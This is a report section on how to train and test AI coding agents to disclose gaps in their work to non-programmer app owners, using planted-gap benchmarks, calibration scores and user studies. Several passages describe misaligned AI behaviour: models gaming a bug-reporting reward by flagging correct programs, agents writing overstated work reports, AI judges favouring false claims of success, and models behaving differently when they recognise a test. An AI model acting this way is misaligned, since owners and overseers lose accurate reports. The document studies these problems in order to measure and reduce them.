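If a developer rewards every disclosed gap, the easiest way for a model to score well is to disclose gaps whether or not they exist. Bottman and Oblomkov saw something close to this when they trained two models to judge short programs. A model could call a program correct and earn a fixed reward without any check. It could also call the program buggy and give an input meant to make it fail, which earned a reward only if the program did fail on that input. The ratio in the table is the expected reward for reporting a bug in a faulty program, divided by the reward for calling it correct.

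| Training | Correct programs called correct, first model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% |
| Ratio of 2 | 79% | 78% |
| Ratio of 3 | 45% | 52% |
| Ratio of 1.25, faulty programs only | 0% | Not tried |

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy, although they were never rewarded for it. Training on faulty programs also changed how the models judged correct ones. The last row is the most relevant to disclosure training, because a developer might well collect hundreds of apps with known gaps and no complete ones. After 30 training steps on faulty programs alone, the model didn't call any correct program correct.

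So the training set needs sound work, and a false caveat needs to cost something. Suppose a true caveat earns 1, a false one costs *f*, and saying nothing earns 0. If the model thinks there is a probability *q* that the gap exists, a caveat pays when

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *f* > 0, or *q* > *f* / (1 + *f*).

With no penalty for false warnings, the model should warn about everything. With a penalty of 1, it should warn when the gap is more likely than not. That threshold would be far too high for exposed patient notes, where the earlier illustrative figures justified a delay at a 4% chance of exposure, which corresponds to a penalty of about 0.04. For a misaligned button, a penalty of 4 would have the model warn only when the gap is at least 80% likely. The penalty should therefore be lower when a missed gap would do more harm to the people who use the work.

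The logic puzzles give indirect evidence that such a penalty would help. On solvable puzzles, a correct answer with proof earned a much higher reward than wrongly calling the puzzle unsolvable, and raising the reward for honesty on unsolvable puzzles increased such errors by only a point or two. Bottman and Oblomkov's theory predicts this, but the puzzles differ from the programs in other ways, and neither experiment varied the penalty alone.

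A penalty for false caveats won't discourage vague ones. "The app may need additional security hardening" is true of almost any app, so a grader could rarely mark it false. The grader should give credit only for caveats that name a specific gap or missing test, and deduct a little for each caveat that does neither.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* proposes a way to check that a reporting score behaves as intended. The developer writes three reports on the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one over-hedged. If the agent tested four of a booking app's nine pages, the overstated report would say that patients can open only their own notes. The faithful report would name the four tested pages and the five untested ones. The over-hedged report would say that nobody can guarantee the privacy of any page. The score for the work should be the same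 for all three, and the score for reporting should be highest for the faithful report. Nobody has yet tested whether training on such a score makes reports more faithful without making the agent worse at the work.

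## Testing whether disclosure is accurate and useful

A developer who has trained a model to disclose gaps still has to check that it does so on unfamiliar work. An automatic test can measure how accurately the model reports what is missing, but the developer needs a study with people to learn whether the reports help someone like the physiotherapist decide what to do.

### Planting the gaps

The tester starts with a complete app that experts have checked, such as a booking app, and makes copies that each lack something. One copy has no access check, and another has no backups. The tester gives the model a copy and asks it to finish the app and hand it over. Because the tester removed the missing parts, they know what a truthful work report should mention.

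The app should still seem to work after code is deleted for the test. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tests how well weaker models can review the work of stronger ones. It deletes a component that the program loads, the working code behind a feature that still appears to exist, or one branch of the logic while everything else keeps running. Deleting a single branch most closely matches the gaps in this setting, because the owner would often discover the other two deletions by trying the app.

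The tester also has to confirm that each planted gap is real and possible to find. Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the files relevant to each planted defect and checked that it reported the defect, then removed the defect and checked that it no longer did. For the booking app, one invented patient should be able to open another's notes in the flawed copy but not in the complete one.

A good model may fix the gap, which is better than disclosing it, so the tester should examine the app again at handover and score disclosure only on the gaps that remain. Some tasks should include gaps the model can't close, such as a setting in an account it can't access. Otherwise, the best models would have nothing to disclose.

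As in training, some of the apps should be complete, so that a model can't score well by always giving warnings. The complete apps have to resemble the flawed ones. In part of the *Groundability* collection, every piece of work that contained a code change was acceptable, and every unacceptable piece contained no change. That part is a fair test for false alarms, but a reviewer could get all of those verdicts right just by checking for a change.

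### Asking as an owner would

The prompts should come from people who can't program. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* cites a study by Feldman and Anderson in which even minimal training in computer science improved people's prompts. The non-programmers' successful prompts worked less than half the time when the researchers resubmitted them.

A test prompt should contain only what a non-expert would know to write. A physiotherapist could write "My patients need to start booking on Monday, can you get it ready?", but "Check the row-level security before deployment" would show the model which problem to look for. The tester should also avoid adding professional phrases, since the words "ready for production" more than halved the rate of flaws in the experiment by Deng and colleagues.

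Each task needs several runs. If a model discloses a particular gap 70% of the time, three runs will all give the same result only 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). With 20 runs, the measured rate will typically be within about ten percentage points of the true one. More runs don't make up for testing too few apps. A hundred runs on five apps will measure precisely how the model handles those apps, but will show very little about how it handles other apps.

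### Counting caveats

Suppose the apps contain 100 planted gaps. The model gives 120 caveats, of which 60 each match a different planted gap. Here recall is the share of gaps disclosed, and precision the share of caveats that were correct:

Recall = 60 ÷ 100 = 60%

Precision = 60 ÷ 120 = 50%

The model left out 40 gaps, and half of its warnings matched no gap the tester had planted. The F1 score, which reflects both kinds of error, is about 55%, but reporting them separately is better because missed gaps and false alarms harm owners in different ways.

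These figures depend on what counts as a match between a caveat and an actual gap. "The app may need additional security hardening" is too vague to match a missing access check. A repeated caveat should count once, and a sentence that names three gaps should count as three caveats.

Counting every gap equally can also favour the wrong model. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of AI code reviewers, weights critical findings at 4, high-severity ones at 2, medium ones at 1 and low ones at 0.5. Suppose 20 of the 100 planted gaps are critical and 80 are low-severity. Their total weight is 20 × 4 + 80 × 0.5 = 120.

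| | Critical gaps disclosed | Low-severity gaps disclosed | Plain recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 of 20 | 56 of 80 | 60% | 44 ÷ 120 = 37% |
| Model B | 18 of 20 | 27 of 80 | 45% | 85.5 ÷ 120 = 71% |

Model A wins on plain recall although it missed 16 of the 20 critical gaps. Weighting puts model B well ahead.

The tester should assign each defect's severity before seeing any results, preferably by a written rule. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), an AI judge assesses a defect's impact, how many setups it affects and how easy it is to detect, and a formula combines these into a severity rating. Critical defects include data loss and a security bypass that is possible in an ordinary setup.

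Even these weights may understate the difference between critical and low-severity gaps. They make one critical gap count as much as eight low-severity ones, but in the earlier illustrative figures the expected harm was £5,000 from the exposed notes and £1.80 from the misaligned button. The results should therefore report recall on critical gaps separately.

### Scoring stated confidence

Many of the model's claims are uncertain, so the tester can also ask how confident it is that each feature works. It is best to ask after the model delivers its report, because an earlier question about backups, for example, would prompt it to mention them in the report.

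The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far these answers are from what happened. If the model gives a probability *p* that a feature works, and *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score for that answer is

(*p* − *y*)².

Lower scores are better. If a model assigns 90% confidence to a feature working, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if the feature fails and (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it works. The model's overall score is the average over all its answers. The reward for calibrated confidence described in the section on training is 1 minus this score.

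*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) shows why calibration alone isn't enough, using two agents that review code. One gives every submission 70% confidence. The other gives 95% to the correct submissions and 30% to the faulty ones. If 70% of submissions are correct, the first agent is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its answers to choose which submissions to check. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21, and the other agent's is about 0.03.

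A low Brier score can also come from an easy test. If 95% of features work, a model that answers "95%" every time scores 0.0475 without examining anything. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about forecasting rain in a rainforest. The usual remedy is a skill score, which compares the model's Brier score *B* with the score from always stating the average success rate *r*:

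Skill = 1 − *B* / (*r* × (1 − *r*)).

The model that always gives 95% confidence has a skill score of zero. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) adjusted models' confidence to match how often their code passed its tests. Brier scores improved greatly, but skill scores stayed near zero on one of the paper's two sets of tasks, so the adjusted confidence there barely helped to tell working code from broken code.

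The Brier score doesn't show whether a model is too confident or too cautious. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) measures this by subtracting the share of successes from the average stated confidence. If a model is 90% sure of each of ten features and six work, the gap is +30 percentage points, and an owner who believed the model would launch too readily.

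### OpenAI's Model Spec Evals

OpenAI's tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec are one of the few public attempts to score this kind of conduct. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 specific points in the Spec. Each prompt is a short conversation with a rubric that briefly explains what would count as compliance. Models such as GPT-5 helped write them, and a researcher reviewed each one. The team also wrote sample responses, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked that a grader using the rubric agreed with those labels.

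The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the conversation, the model's response and the rubric, then gives a score from 1 to 7. OpenAI takes the median of five scores and counts 6 or 7 as compliant. According to the instructions for *Model Spec Evals*, OpenAI sampled 20 responses to each prompt for the published results.

GPT-5 Thinking did best overall, at 89%. Guo and Wolfe report that honesty and transparency improved in newer models, but the text of their post gives no separate figures for these or for expressing uncertainty. The instructions include a sample run with GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, which complied on 66.7% of the prompts about seeking the truth and 39.3% of those about doing the best work. This run is mainly an illustration, because it used one response per prompt and, by default, one grader score.

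The public prompts are simple everyday conversations, and OpenAI tests agents separately with internal evaluations. The suite also averages fewer than three prompts per point, too few to measure any single rule precisely. Its check on the rubrics is still worth copying. Before using a grader for disclosure, a tester can try it on the overstated, faithful and over-hedged reports described earlier.

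Four searches of the preprint site arXiv found no 2026 benchmark that scores how well models tell lay users about gaps in their work. The searches covered disclosing gaps to non-experts, proactive disclosure to lay users, vibe-coding warnings and honest self-reporting. They did not cover the general web, so such a benchmark may exist elsewhere.

*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study, comes closest to measuring disclosure. The study will count the outside software libraries that an agent adds to a project and calculate the share that the agent names in its reply, which is recall for one kind of disclosure. It will compare agents with and without an instruction to list every new library, and the plan predicts that even the instructed agents will leave some out.

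### Whether owners make better decisions

A model could score perfectly on all these measures without helping the physiotherapist. For example, its work report might correctly say, "Row-level security is not enabled on the notes table." The grader would record a match, but the physiotherapist might not understand the warning and send patients the link anyway.

A study of app owners by He and colleagues suggests that this is a real danger. Thirty people, most with little programming experience, each had AI agents build an app from their own idea in two different ways. Before deciding whether to release an app, each owner had to try its core functions, and the system showed them the completed checks and unresolved issues. The owners judged 57 of the 60 final versions ready to release, although none was recorded as meeting the system's own readiness criteria.

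Some of those decisions may have been reasonable. The criteria were strict, since any reported issue sent an app back for revision, and some of the apps used only made-up data. He and colleagues measured which app people preferred and trusted, not whether they were right to release it. But their results show that extra checks can make people less careful. Ten of the 30 said feedback from AppLooper, which used several agents to check each version, made them less inclined to try the app again themselves, compared with three for the simpler process.

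A study of disclosure should therefore measure decisions. It would recruit people who can't program but might commission an app, such as practice managers, shopkeepers and club secretaries. Each participant would try several apps, read the work report for each, and choose whether to launch the app, get help first or stop the project. Experts would decide beforehand which choice was right for each app. Stopping would be right for a project like the employee-departure model described earlier, because no developer could repair it without new data.

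The study would assign participants at random to one of three kinds of report. The first never contains a caveat. The second always ends with "The app may need additional security hardening." The third contains the four-part caveat described earlier when the app has a gap, and no caveat when the app is sound. The table uses invented numbers to show why the study needs both sound and flawed apps.

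| Work report | Right decision on sound apps | Right decision on flawed apps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caveat | 95% | 10% | 52.5% |
| Generic caveat | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Specific caveat | 90% | 80% | 85% |

If the study used only flawed apps, the generic caveat would seem to help a great deal, raising correct decisions from 10% to 45%. Including the sound apps shows that it only made people more cautious about everything. The results should report flawed and sound apps in separate columns, because the average depends on how common flawed apps are. If nine apps in ten were flawed, someone who refused to launch any of them could be right most of the time without reading the disclosures.

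Real models make mistakes, so the group with specific caveats should also see a few wrong reports. Some safe apps would carry a false warning, so that the study can measure the harm false alarms do. Some flawed apps would carry no warning, because people who have seen the model name several gaps may assume that an app without a caveat is safe. A study with only accurate reports would miss this effect.

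Small studies will detect only large effects. If each person makes one decision, a study that meets the usual statistical standards needs about 27 people in each group to distinguish 45% correct decisions from 80%, and about 290 in each group to distinguish 70% from 80%.

### What owners do next

Recording only the final choice misses much of a caveat's effect. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings in chatbots, sorts people's next messages into four types, which would also suit the booking app. The owner might challenge the caveat ("That's wrong, I tested it"), try to verify it ("Are you sure?"), ask for clarification ("Does it matter if only my staff use it?") or carry on ("Make the button blue"). The researchers should also record what people do outside the chat, such as logging in with a second account or phoning a developer.

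When an owner asks for help, the study can measure how much time the disclosure saves the developer who provides it. The owner sends the developer whatever they think is useful, and the developer repairs the app without knowing which kind of report the owner received. The repair is timed until an independent test passes, for example one checking that a patient can no longer open another patient's notes. This includes any time spent investigating false alarms. Each developer should see a given app only once, because after repairing it they know where the flaw is.

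Expert time is expensive, so this part could use a sample of the apps. It would still provide a direct comparison of repair times with and without a list of known gaps, which none of the surveys of reviewers could provide.

### False alarms that are real gaps

An app can have gaps other than those planted for a test. If the model reports one, a test that recognises only planted gaps will count the report as a false alarm. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) acknowledges that its scoring does this whenever a reviewer correctly spots a pre-existing defect.

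*CodeReviewBench* (2026) found signs of the problem in a widely used set of 50 code changes with 136 listed issues. It looked for comments that were counted as false but that at least three independent families of tools agreed on, since some of these may be real issues missing from the list. Agreement doesn't prove that they are real, because the tools may make the same mistakes. The list also had doubtful entries, including six issues that none of 20 tools found and at least three others that were wrong or debatable.

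*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) therefore does not report precision. That avoids a misleading number but leaves false alarms unmeasured. A better remedy is to have experts examine every unmatched caveat. In the earlier example, if 30 of the 60 unmatched caveats describe real gaps, precision rises from 50% to 75%. Recall should still use only the 100 planted gaps, because nobody knows how many unplanted ones the model missed.

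### Judges that prefer confidence

Testers often use an AI judge to read the reports. The judges that Advani tested tended to believe confident closing messages. They also consistently rated agents that admitted failure as bigger failures than agents that falsely claimed success. A disclosure benchmark with such a judge would reward agents for falsely claiming success.

Letting the judge inspect the work helps, but it may not be enough. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but failed the work anyway because a false note from an "expert" contradicted this. A panel of judges may not solve the problem either. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time would reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but only 80% of the time if they all made the same mistakes.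 *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that its own panels helped so little because the judges shared errors.

Confident wording is less likely to sway a judge who is asked a narrower question. The judge can read only one caveat and a description of one planted gap, and decide whether they refer to the same problem. The tester can also rewrite some reports in a more confident tone, without changing the facts, and check that the scores stay the same.

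Human experts should also grade a sample, though they won't be a perfect standard. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), an AI judge matched the majority of three expert developers on 71.7% of 60 code reviews. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, so some of the judge's apparent errors came from questions on which the experts disagreed.

### Models that recognise the test

A model may disclose more gaps when it detects signs that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that leading models can distinguish records of tests from records of real use far better than chance. It is less clear how much this changes their behaviour. In some experiments, raising or lowering models' awareness of a test changed their behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. In another, adding or removing a model's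 remarks about being tested had at most small effects.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

An app with patients called "Test One" and "Test Two" and a single obvious gap looks like a test. Testers can make the test harder to recognize by using real unfinished projects, with their owners' permission, and leaving the ordinary clutter in place. They should also keep the apps private so that future models don't learn the answers in training. The best check is to compare the results with a sample of real sessions, again with permission. If a model discloses 80% of serious gaps in the test and 40% in real use, the 40% is the figure that matters to owners.

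### Developers standing in for owners

Developers and AI models playing the owner are poor substitutes for physiotherapists in testing whether a caveat makes sense to someone without technical knowledge. Developers are easier to recruit, and using an AI model is easier still. But a developer who reads that row-level security is off will stop the launch, and researchers will conclude that the caveat works, even though a physiotherapist might not understand it.

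A study by He and colleagues found no significant link between participants' technical background and which app they preferred or trusted. This is weak evidence that developers can stand in for owners, because the study had only 30 participants and didn't measure whether they understood a particular gap. A disclosure study can test understanding directly by asking people to explain the caveat in their own words before they decide. An owner who can repeat "row-level security" but can't say who can read the notes hasn't understood the caveat, even if they happen to make the right choice.
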